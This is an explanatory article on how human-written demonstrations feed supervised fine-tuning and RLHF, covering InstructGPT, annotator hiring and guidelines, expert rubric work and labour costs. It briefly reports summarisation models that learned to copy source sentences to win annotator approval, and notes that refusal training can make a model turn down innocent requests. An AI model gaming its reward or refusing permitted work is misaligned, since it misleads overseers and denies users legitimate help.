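# Human-written demonstrations as the starting point for reinforcement learning from human feedback

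## What human-written demonstrations are and where they enter training

A human-written demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer that a person wrote. The prompt can be a question, an instruction or a document to summarise. Developers use demonstrations to train a language model to imitate the answers. They have often trained a model on thousands of these pairs before starting reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's own answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

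Imitation comes first because a language model initially learns only to continue text. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given, even a request. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

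### One prompt from start to finish

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions. The paper includes a prompt that is useful for following the whole process. It was written by an annotator, a person paid to write demonstrations or judge answers. The prompt defines "serendipity" and ends with "Use the word in a sentence."

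GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, continued with "Serendipity is the ability to see something good in something bad" instead of writing such a sentence. It then repeated the instruction and did the same with two more definitions. This is a sensible prediction, because a page with one vocabulary exercise probably has more.

The annotator answered: "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity." Prompt and answer together make one demonstration.

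Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability the model gives to demonstrated answers. It uses the same next-token objective that produced the base model, on different text. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated answer with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, training reduces the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the example, training raises the probability of "Running" after the prompt, then of "into" after "Running", and so on to the end of the sentence. Nothing in the formula measures quality, so a clumsy demonstration pulls on the parameters in the same way as a good one. After many demonstrations the model tends to respond to an instruction with an answer. This is the starting model, the one from which reinforcement learning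 begins.

Annotators now judge answers instead of writing them. Suppose the starting model produces two answers to the serendipity prompt, one a correct sentence and the other a reworded definition. (This pair is invented; the paper prints no comparison for this prompt.) An annotator who picks the correct sentence has made a preference comparison. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

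The comparisons train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score $r(x, y)$. The scores get their meaning from the predictions they make about annotators:

$$P(\text{annotator prefers } y_a \text{ to } y_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_a) - r(x, y_b))}}$$

If the correct sentence scores 1.5 and the reworded definition 0.5, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the sentence is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the recorded choices. Only the gap between scores affects the predictions, so developers can set the zero point anywhere. Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of the annotators' demonstrations, so a positive score means that the reward model scores an answer higher than the average demonstration.

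In the last step, the model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each score with the prediction of a second network, the critic. PPO reinforces answers that beat the prediction and limits how far each update can move the model. Ouyang and colleagues also applied a KL penalty, which lowers the reward more as the model's answer probabilities move further from those of the starting model.

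The finished InstructGPT answered the serendipity prompt by restating the definition and then telling a story about a woman named Lori, who moves to a new city and by chance finds a marketing job she loves. The answer is correct and about four times as long as the annotator's. One sample is little evidence of how the model answers on average, but it does show that the final model need not sound like its demonstrations. The reinforcement learning stage used only prompts from customers, so it could not have included this annotator-written prompt.

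No later stage trains directly on the sentence about Margaret, but the demonstrations still affect those stages. Models trained on them wrote most of the answers that InstructGPT's annotators compared. During reinforcement learning, the KL penalty measures how far the model has moved from the one trained on the demonstrations.

### Rewards from automatic checks

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program sets the reward instead of a human judge, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or running the model's code against a set of tests. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He dates the term to his group's work on Tülu 3 in the autumn of 2024 and credits DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with making the method famous. The method would suit the serendipity prompt badly, because a program can confirm that the word occurs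 in the answer but has no simple way to test whether the sentence uses it well.

Work of this kind often replaces PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it needs no critic. This saves a lot of memory because the critic is typically as large as the model being trained (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Both algorithms can update a model using rewards from either a reward model or an automatic check.

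When answers are judged against their group's average and rewards are right-or-wrong, every answer scores exactly the average if all are correct or all are wrong. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that such a group gives no learning signal apart from the KL penalty. This matters for demonstrations because a starting model that fails a problem on every attempt learns nothing about that problem from the reward alone.

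### Who wrote the prompt and who wrote the answer

The term "human data" is ambiguous. A person may have written the prompt, the answer, both or neither, and developers may have commissioned the text for training or found it already written.

InstructGPT's training prompts and answers did not always come from the same source, so they need to be described separately. For supervised fine-tuning, annotators wrote all the answers and 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts. Customers of OpenAI's programming interface wrote the other 1,430. For reinforcement learning, all 31,144 training prompts came from customers, and the model generated the answers itself.

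OpenAI had annotators invent the first batch of prompts because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. The annotators also wrote the answers, and OpenAI trained a first model on these demonstrations and released it for testing in early 2021. Customers then sent that model the kind of requests the researchers had been missing, which helped supply later prompts.

If a member of the public types a question into a chatbot and a developer trains another model on the exchange, the prompt is human-written but the demonstration is model-written, because the answer was sampled from a language model. This is true even if people filtered or edited the answer afterwards.

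Developers have more control over text they commission than over text they find. When they commission answers, they can choose the writers, give them instructions and reject poor work. Found text was written for other purposes, which may have had little to do with providing a good example.

### From found text to commissioned answers

Researchers developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to chatbots, and its early use on language models involved no commissioned answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied reinforcement learning to GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3, using a reward model trained on human choices. Annotators picked the best of four outputs at a time. For two of the tasks, continuing a passage in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2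 on existing text from books, which taught it to write like a book without showing it the target style. People preferred continuations from the model trained with 5,000 human choices to those from the model without this training 86% of the time.

The method worked less well for summarisation. After 60,000 human choices, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that some annotators were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The experiments still showed that reinforcement learning from preferences can run without human-written demonstrations, at least where the base model can already produce outputs worth choosing between.

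A year later, much of the same team trained models by imitation before applying reinforcement learning, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They used posts from the discussion site Reddit whose writers had added their own short summaries, labelled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). They filtered some three million posts down to 123,169 and fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to predict the summaries. Each writer had produced both the prompt and the answer, and nobody had commissioned either. The fine-tuned model then produced the first summaries for annotators to compare, and it provided the initial parameters for both the reward model and the model that went through reinforcement learning.

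Annotators preferred the resulting summaries to the Reddit users' own. A model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of these comparisons after reinforcement learning, while a model ten times its size that had only imitated the Reddit summaries won 43%. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their advantage. The Reddit users had also written theirs casually, without trying to meet the researchers' standard. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fairer baseline would have been an equal quantity of high-quality demonstrations, which they could not afford to collect. Their study therefore shows that RLHF beat imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries, but not how far carefully commissioned summaries would have closed the gap.

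Researchers had to commission answers once the task used a format that the base model had not been trained on. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by operating a text-only web browser with commands for searching, following links and quoting passages. A base model could not use the browser because it had not learned which commands were valid. The team therefore recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people doing the task and fine-tuned GPT-3 to issue the same commands. Each demonstration included the person's browsing actions as well as the written answer. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, so this is a case of found prompts with commissioned answers. Nakano and colleagues remark that many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort replies, whereas it is easier to keep intent and effort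 consistent with paid demonstrators.

WebGPT added a reward model trained on comparisons, since imitation alone was not expected to make the model much better than the people it imitated. The best system sampled 64 answers from the imitating model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Annotators preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. This system used no reinforcement learning, which had produced a smaller gain than choosing among many samples and added little when combined with it.

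InstructGPT combined these pieces to handle general requests instead of a single task. Its three steps were supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, training a reward model on comparisons, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. In the evaluation by Ouyang and colleagues, annotators liked the plain GPT-3 outputs least. Adding well-chosen examples to the prompt improved the outputs, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations improved them more, and reinforcement learning improved them further. Annotators chose the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) that the InstructGPT models were now the default on its API.

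Lambert treats these three steps as the canonical recipe. In his description of current practice, supervised fine-tuning still comes first and training on preferences follows, but the process also includes reinforcement learning on checkable answers. This order is not required, and he notes that today's base models can learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems without prior fine-tuning. Where supervised fine-tuning is still used, humans often no longer write all the answers. Open projects such as Alpaca and Vicuna, which followed soon after ChatGPT, started with limited human-written data and added text from language models.

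## How demonstrations are commissioned, written and checked

InstructGPT is a useful example of how demonstrations are produced from start to finish, because Ouyang and colleagues described both the writers and their answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and its researchers trained them for the project, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

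### Finding the prompts

Production starts with the prompts, which set the tasks to be demonstrated. OpenAI asked its annotators to write three kinds. A plain prompt could be any task the annotator thought of, as long as the tasks varied. A few-shot prompt combined an instruction with several queries and their answers. A user-based prompt was based on a use described in an application for access to OpenAI's API. To protect the applicants' privacy, one annotator rewrote the applications as vague tasks without identifying details, and annotators then wrote prompts to match.

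Customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models. OpenAI notified users there that it might train on what they typed. It left out prompts sent by customers' finished products, removed prompts that shared a long opening with another, and took no more than about 200 from any one organisation. It also filtered personal information out of the training set. OpenAI put all of each organisation's prompts into just one of the training, validation and test sets. Otherwise a model might have done well in tests after training on nearly identical requests from the same customer.

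Some customer prompts are hard to interpret. The paper's examples, which are fictional but modelled on real prompts, include "start with where" and an unfinished sentence about a man who goes to the market every day. OpenAI told annotators to infer the customer's intent as well as they could and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The demonstrations therefore over-represent requests that an outsider could understand.

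### Why 13,000 examples were not 13,000 pieces of writing

Annotators wrote the prompts for most of InstructGPT's training demonstrations. OpenAI built several demonstrations from a single few-shot prompt, so the annotators' writing was less varied than one would expect from the number of demonstrations.

One of the paper's examples is an instruction to give the sentiment of a tweet. Suppose an annotator adds five tweets and labels each one "Positive" or "Negative". OpenAI could put four of the labelled tweets in the prompt, add the fifth without its label, and use the missing label as the demonstrated answer. Leaving out a different label each time gives five demonstrations. In general, $K$ query-answer pairs give $K$ demonstrations, each with the other $K-1$ pairs in its prompt. All five tweet demonstrations teach the same task, and any two of their prompts share three of their four labelled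 tweets.

The lengths of the prompts and answers fit this account. The figures below cover the training and validation sets together, with lengths in tokens.

| Who wrote the prompt | Demonstrations | Average prompt | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 12,845 | 437 | 38 | 18 |
| Customers | 1,533 | 153 | 88 | 39 |

In a demonstration built from a few-shot prompt, the prompt is long because it contains worked examples, but the answer may be one word. That would explain why annotators' prompts were nearly three times as long as customers' on average but received answers less than half as long. Half the answers to annotators' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

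Multiplying the counts by the average lengths gives about 620,000 tokens of demonstrated answers. Answers to customers' prompts make up 11% of the demonstrations but 22% of these tokens. Supervised fine-tuning sums the loss over tokens, so each group's share of tokens is probably a better measure of its effect on the model than its share of examples. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many distinct instructions there were, so the number of separate tasks is unknown.

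### Choosing the annotators

OpenAI recruited its contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Candidates took a screening test with four parts:

- They flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political material. The researchers compared the flags with their own.
- They ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
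- They wrote answers to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the ratings.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could do this across many groups, but it could not legally hire people by demographic criteria.

The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was subjective.

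Only one part of the test involved writing a demonstration, and it used only sensitive prompts. Annotators later marked just 0.9% of the training prompts for demonstrations as having sensitive content, against 6.9% of those for comparisons. The screening therefore suited judging answers better than writing them. A candidate could pass without writing a demonstration for a non-sensitive request, such as explaining the derivative of the sine function, which is another of the paper's examples.

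OpenAI later surveyed the annotators anonymously, and 19 replied. About three-quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. About half had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, 37% had a master's, and none had a doctorate. All 19 agreed that the instructions were clear, while about a third found the work repetitive. The survey was voluntary and fewer than half the team answered it, so it may overrepresent people who liked the job. It also provides little evidence about the backgrounds and values that annotators brought to their work.

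### Deciding what a good answer is

Annotators need to know which quality to prioritise when two conflict. While collecting training data, including demonstrations, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but it reversed the order for the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues say that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about, but that training a model to refuse requests raised design questions they left for later. Different applications carry different risks, and a model that learns to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

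The guidance also changed during the project. The researchers gave feedback, learned more about what they wanted to measure, and amended confusing or inconsistent instructions. Demonstrations written months apart may therefore follow somewhat different rules, although training treats them alike.

The paper includes part of the instructions for the final evaluations, which show how detailed such guidance can be. Under these instructions, a helpful answer addresses the question the user meant to ask and does not assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful answer corrects any false claim the question rests on. Truthfulness and harmlessness normally take priority over helpfulness, but evaluators should prefer a much more helpful answer that is only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject is high-stakes, such as medicine or law. For borderline cases, OpenAI asked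 evaluators which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Evaluators can still reasonably disagree about what counts as "slightly" less truthful.

For Llama 2-Chat, a chat model released in 2023, Meta instead asked annotators for answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. It told them to put harmlessness before helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) prints two of the resulting demonstrations. In the first, the user asks for a poem to help them remember the first ten chemical elements, with a line for each, and the annotator writes ten rhyming lines. In the second, the user asks to be insulted in a brutal comic roast that includes swearing. The annotator refuses, calls vulgar language and deliberate hurt unacceptable, and suggests constructive feedback instead.

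Under OpenAI's instruction to put helpfulness first, an annotator would have had good reason to write the roast, because the user asked for it and was its only target. Each answer could correctly follow its own developer's rules, so neither annotator was necessarily careless. This is a reason to read the instructions before comparing the quality of two sets of demonstrations.

### Checking the answers

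A second reader can easily find some faults. In the poem about the elements, a reviewer can count the lines, check their order and correct the spelling. Meta used demonstrations only after reviewers had approved them. Reviewers could fix small errors themselves, but they rejected answers that needed major changes and sent the writer feedback.

Ouyang and colleagues do not report that every InstructGPT demonstration was approved in this way. OpenAI relied on choosing suitable people and then working closely with them. Some poor examples may have got through. The shortest answer to a customer's prompt is recorded as zero tokens long, which suggests that at least one was blank.

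Reviewers have more trouble with matters of judgement. When InstructGPT's annotators compared model answers, they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. This suggests that screening did not produce a team with unusually uniform taste, though it had other purposes, such as finding people who would notice offensive text. If people differ this often over which answer is better, whether a demonstration is approved depends partly on who reviews it.

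Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes closer checking in mathematics. A model writes out its reasoning, and a mathematician finds the first wrong line and replaces it with a correct step. The model then tries again from that point. A sound solution typically takes up to three or four corrections. Other mathematicians on the platform must approve every prompt and its answer, and half of the tasks workers receive are reviews. The finished solution is a model-written answer with human corrections.

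### Open collections

Open collections of human-written demonstrations have drawn on several kinds of writer. Volunteers built OpenAssistant by writing both the user's and the assistant's side of conversations and rating one another's messages. The software company Databricks had its employees write the Dolly collection and told them not to use generative AI or copy from the web, except from Wikipedia for certain kinds of task. For Aya, fluent speakers of many languages wrote new examples, edited existing ones and rated each other's work. Paid annotators wrote No Robots, a collection released by Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. Its task categories came from InstructGPT.

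A company whose employees write the demonstrations can give them firm rules, but their jobs and interests influence the tasks they invent. Volunteers bring a wider range of languages and subjects, and they choose what to work on. OpenAssistant and Aya sorted volunteers' work using ratings from other contributors. This spreads the checking across many people but risks rewarding whatever most of them like. A developer that hires annotators can specify the mix of tasks in advance and turn away weak writers, as OpenAI did with its screening test.

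### Expert answers and rubrics in 2026

By 2026, commissioned writing had moved towards longer tasks and specialist writers. For *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. Many worked through Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers and whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) relayed reports that OpenAI was working with Juilliard music students to teach a model to compose, and with former investment bankers on entry-level Wall Street tasks.

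Selection has changed as well. According to Contrary Research, every Mercor candidate has a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which asks about their CV and tests their knowledge of their field. Candidates can retake it up to three times. Some roles also require a written exercise in which candidates use a rubric, a list of grading criteria, to analyse prompts and answers.

One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former journalist and marketer he calls Katya, joined a project with hundreds of other people. They wrote a prompt that someone might give a chatbot, then the ideal answer, and then a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the material. An InstructGPT annotator who labelled a tweet "Positive" also produced a demonstration, with far less effort, so the number of demonstrations alone is a poor measure of the work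 involved.

Developers can train a model to imitate the expert's ideal answer through supervised fine-tuning. They can also have a person or another model score new answers against the expert's checklist, or rubric, which makes reinforcement learning possible on tasks where no program can check the result. Dzieza explains that AI companies have paid professionals to write rubrics for advertising copy and financial analysis because neither can be tested automatically. Mercor's chief executive discusses why AI developers need rubrics more than raw text in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. He has a commercial interest, since his company supplies the people who write them.

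The work is often divided among several people. Some of Dzieza's interviewees wrote rubrics and others graded them. Some took a finished rubric and wrote the ideal answer to fit it, which the industry calls a "golden output". Others explained every step that led to the golden output, in the style of a chatbot's internal reasoning. The order probably matters. Someone who writes the answer first may turn its incidental features into requirements in the rubric. Starting with the rubric may lead to an answer that meets every criterion but reads badly.

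The prompts have also changed since InstructGPT, when OpenAI's customers sent in whatever requests they had. Developers now sometimes ask for "stumpers", requests that their current model fails to handle, which can take considerable time and creativity to find. In one kind of project, professionals play the staff of an imaginary company and produce a hundred or more documents about a project, such as a mining firm's plan to enter the data-centre business. A second team uses the documents to set tasks that the model fails, then writes new rubrics and golden outputs for them. Demonstrations chosen this way concentrate on a model's weaknesses and don't represent well what users ordinarily ask.

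Experts also do much of their work without writing answers. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa who works for Mercor after her day job. She belongs to a team of 40 contractors who write tasks based on fictional cases. In one task, a model has to write the social and developmental history of a primary-school pupil who needs a special education plan. The contractors supply the prompt and a file containing school records, a medical report, and notes from interviews with the parents and the child. A different team reviews the history the model writes.

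### Time pressure and pasted answers

Expert annotators can get poor instructions too. Lawyers, designers, writers and scientists told Dzieza that inexperienced managers had given them contradictory directions. When a television producer working for Mercor looked for guidance, he got a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment". Managers also kept the developer's name secret, and Katya never learned what her first project was for. InstructGPT's annotators could ask questions of the researchers who would use the answers they wrote. Workers further down a supply chain have to guess what the developer wants, and their guesses will differ.

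Deadlines make matters worse. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that projects demanded more and allowed less time as they went on. One retail specialist had to write prompts asking for business dashboards that a model could not produce. Her target fell from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. She switched off the software that monitored her computer and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make her prompt too difficult for them. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the prompt sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make the wording more human.

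Data companies forbid this because they are selling human expertise. They say they need monitoring software to catch it, but in this case the worker turned the software off. The television producer turned it off while he read instructions and finished slow tasks, so that he would appear to meet his targets. Recorded hours can therefore understate how long a careful answer took, and they do not prove that a person wrote it.

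Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West studied whether paid annotators were using chatbots. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from human ones and recorded keystrokes to help tell typed text from pasted text. They estimated that a large minority of the workers had used a language model. This estimate does not carry over directly to experts writing long answers, because summarising is an easy job to hand to a chatbot and the workers had not been screened as OpenAI's were.

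Later evidence shows that the problem exists on the expert platforms, but not how large it is. Tangermann (2026), in *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*, reports that a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate the outputs of AI models. Neither Tangermann nor Dzieza says how often this happens. A count of the people caught would also miss the most careful cheats, including anyone who has a chatbot disguise its own writing.

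## What demonstrations cost

A developer that commissions a written answer pays for more than the writing. Someone has to review the answer, some answers fail review, and the company that recruits the writers keeps part of the price. For one usable demonstration, the cost is

$$C = \frac{t\,w + s\,v}{a\,(1 - m)}$$

Here $t$ is the writing time in hours and $w$ is the writer's hourly pay, while $s$ and $v$ are the reviewer's hours and hourly pay. The share of answers that pass review is $a$, and $m$ is the share of the price that the vendor keeps for running costs and profit. Dividing by $a$ adds the cost of rejected answers to the usable ones, so if half the answers fail, the price of each usable one includes the work on two. The formula leaves out costs that don't rise with every answer, such as writing the instructions and training the annotators.

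### Two worked cases

The two cases below are illustrations. Each has 13,000 answers, about as many as InstructGPT's training set.

| | General writing | Expert writing |
|---|---|---|
| Writing time per answer | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| Hourly pay | $31 | $111 |
| Pay per answer | $10.33 | $222 |
| Pay for 13,000 answers | about $134,000 | about $2.9 million |
| Price with review, rejected work and margin | about $323,000 | about $6.9 million |

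The lower hourly rate comes from Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a recruitment page that averages figures from job sites. The higher rate is the average Mercor advertises for its experts, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article from the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

The last row rests on three assumptions: review adds a quarter to the cost of writing, four in five answers pass, and the vendor keeps 35% of the price. Together these make the price 2.4 times the writers' pay. Only the vendor's share has a source, and it is a weak one. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, puts contractors' pay at 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, but that figure covers all of Mercor's business, and other vendors may keep more or less.

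Neither case estimates what OpenAI spent on InstructGPT, since many of its demonstrated answers were too short to need 20 minutes of writing.

The pass rate can also change during a contract. Lambert describes a smaller contract for preference comparisons that costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries, typically for six weeks. Buyers expect to reject more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still agreeing on what good data looks like. He adds that buying human-written answers is less rushed. Annotators have to compare answers from a recent version of the model being trained, so comparisons become outdated as the model changes. A written demonstration doesn't depend on the current model, so a developer can reuse it for the next one.

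### Pay in 2026

Mercor sorts the work into three levels. The rates below are its estimates for early 2026.

| Level | Typical work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Labelling text or images, correcting transcripts, ranking answers | $12–25 |
| Middle | Writing or evaluating prompts and answers, checking translations, testing code | $25–53 |
| Expert | Judging and improving work in medicine, law, finance, science or software | $75–200 or more |

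None of these rates is for demonstrations alone. Someone at the middle level might both write answers and grade a model's answers for the same hourly pay. The experts Dagens PS describes give a model hard problems and then correct its answers. The cost of a demonstration depends on how long it takes to write as well as on the hourly rate.

Pay varies widely between professions. Mercor advertises $110–250 an hour to doctors, $60–150 to lawyers and $60–180 to finance specialists, according to Dagens PS. It has also listed work for software engineers at $70–110 and for management consultants at $100. In January, Fortune (2026) found listings on the company's careers page that paid bilingual experts as little as $10.

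Mercor has given several figures for its average hourly rate. Fortune reported a claimed average of $86. Mercor's home page has since listed an average contracted rate of $91, and Mercor has elsewhere claimed more than $95. Its page for experts gives $111, and Dagens PS cites an estimate of about $125 that chief executive Brendan Foody gave Fast Company. The averages may cover different months or groups of workers. Using $91 instead of $111 lowers the writers' pay in the expert case from $2.9 million to $2.4 million.

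A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a high income, because the work is irregular. Mercor says on its home page that it pays out more than $4 million a day. Split evenly among the roughly 30,000 people who work on the platform each week, that would be about $930 a week each, or roughly ten hours' pay at $91 an hour. Mercor warns that a worker may have plenty of projects one month and few the next, and suggests signing up with two or three platforms.

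### The gap between advertised and received pay

Workers can also earn less per hour than the advertised rate. Mercor tells applicants to allow two to three hours for onboarding and initial assessments. If that time is unpaid, a worker who spends two and a half hours qualifying for ten hours of work at $31 an hour really earns $24.80 an hour. If the project ends after two hours of paid work, the real rate is less than $14 an hour.

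Dagens PS relays a report by Svenska Yle, the Swedish-language service of Finland's public broadcaster, about a company recruiting Swedish-speaking annotators with a promise of at least €26 an hour. Workers on LinkedIn have described receiving as little as €3, though it is not clear that they worked for the same company. The article also mentions Reddit posts about unpaid tests and about interviews that lead to no work.

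Some workers complain that a platform has kept money they had already earned. On the review site Trustpilot, one wrote that their account was closed after accusations of cheating, which they deny, with $3,000 of work unpaid. At $31 an hour, that is almost a hundred hours. This is one person's account at third hand, since Dagens PS has the story from Fast Company. Vendors have a reason to withhold pay for answers pasted from a chatbot, but if they cannot reliably detect these answers, they will also penalise some honest workers.

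Tighter deadlines can lower writers' effective hourly pay without changing the advertised rate. If a vendor pays only for the allowed time, reducing it from eight hours to three and a half, as happened to Dzieza's retail specialist, lowers the vendor's labour cost per task by 56%. A worker who still needs eight hours, and hides the extra time to keep the job, earns 44% of the advertised rate. Part of the saving then comes from unpaid work, but a developer that sees only the lower price may think the writers have become faster.

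### Writing, judging and sampling

Developers can spend the same money on human-written answers, judgements of a model's answers, or answers sampled from another model. The most convenient prices come from *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025), which reports the study's spending on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and collects earlier estimates for human work. The last two rows of the table repeat the illustrations above.

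| Work | Price per example |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o judges answers | $0.0011 |
| GPT-4o writes an answer | $0.0023 |
| A person judges a pair of answers | $0.67 |
| A person writes a short example | $0.50–1.00 |
| A person writes for 20 minutes at $31 an hour | $10.33 |
| An expert writes for two hours at $111 an hour | $222 |

The two human prices that Raghavendra and colleagues quote need careful interpretation. The $0.67 is calculated from Google Cloud's price list for classification work, at about 11 cents per 50 words for 304 words of reading. It excludes the cost of training annotators and any premium for expertise. The $0.50–1.00 comes from Kiela and colleagues (2021), whose Dynabench platform collects human-written examples for testing language models. At $31 an hour, that pays for one or two minutes of work, which is enough to write a short test question but hardly enough to write a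 careful answer to someone's request.

From these figures, writing appears to cost about as much as judging. Raghavendra and colleagues put the ratio between 2:1 and 1:1, though their own numbers give 1.5:1 to 0.75:1. With 20 minutes of writing at $31, the ratio is more than 15:1. Lambert considers it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, which fits the higher ratio better. The gap may narrow for long expert answers, since checking a legal memo can take nearly as long as drafting it.

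Ranking several answers at once, as InstructGPT's annotators did, makes each comparison cheaper still. But the resulting pairs overlap heavily, and Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into one dataset as separate examples. To save money, they also collected only one label for most comparisons. A set of cheap comparisons can therefore contain less information than its size suggests.

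Comparisons can cost a project more in total than demonstrations, even when each one takes less time. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT's reward model and about 13,000 for demonstrations. If ranking the answers to one prompt took more than two-fifths as long as writing a demonstration, OpenAI paid more for the rankings.

Sampling is far cheaper than either kind of human work. At $0.0023 each, 13,000 answers from GPT-4o cost about $30, compared with $134,000 in pay for the general writers. These answers were short solutions to school mathematics problems, and longer ones would cost more. The researchers also sampled several solutions per problem and kept only those with the correct final answer, which raises the cost of each usable answer. But even if only one sample in ten were usable, the total would be about $300. These prices don't measure whether a model's answers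 are as useful for training as a person's.

### Labour and computing power

Once a developer has the demonstrations, training on them takes little computing power. Ouyang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, even though the model went through the demonstrations 16 times. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day. Reinforcement learning took another 60 petaflop/s-days. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the two later stages together added less than 2% to the computing power used in pretraining.

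For a rough conversion into money, suppose a rented chip sustains a tenth of a petaflop per second. At $1.75 an hour, the price Raghavendra and colleagues give for the Nvidia chips they used, supervised fine-tuning would cost about $2,100, reinforcement learning $25,000 and pretraining $1.5 million. The writers' pay is about 65 times the cost of fine-tuning in the general case and nearly twice the cost of pretraining in the expert case.

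These are the costs of the final runs alone, at 2025 rental prices. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on older hardware and also paid for experiments that didn't end up in the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues say that collecting the data and running all the InstructGPT training, including experiments, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they give no dollar amounts. Pretraining has become much more expensive since then, so even a few million dollars of expert writing can be a small part of a large developer's budget.

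The gap between labour and computing costs is larger for small models. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples in about an hour for $1.75, or less than two hundredths of a cent per example. The paper gives $0.00001 per example, which is too low for its own figures. Even a 50-cent human example costs almost 3,000 times as much to obtain as to train on.

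Most of a language model's training text has no such price, because developers took it from the web without paying. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write that text again. It covers 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 and assumes that people write 30 words a minute for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That is about a fifth of a cent per word, or $2.1 billion for a trillion words.

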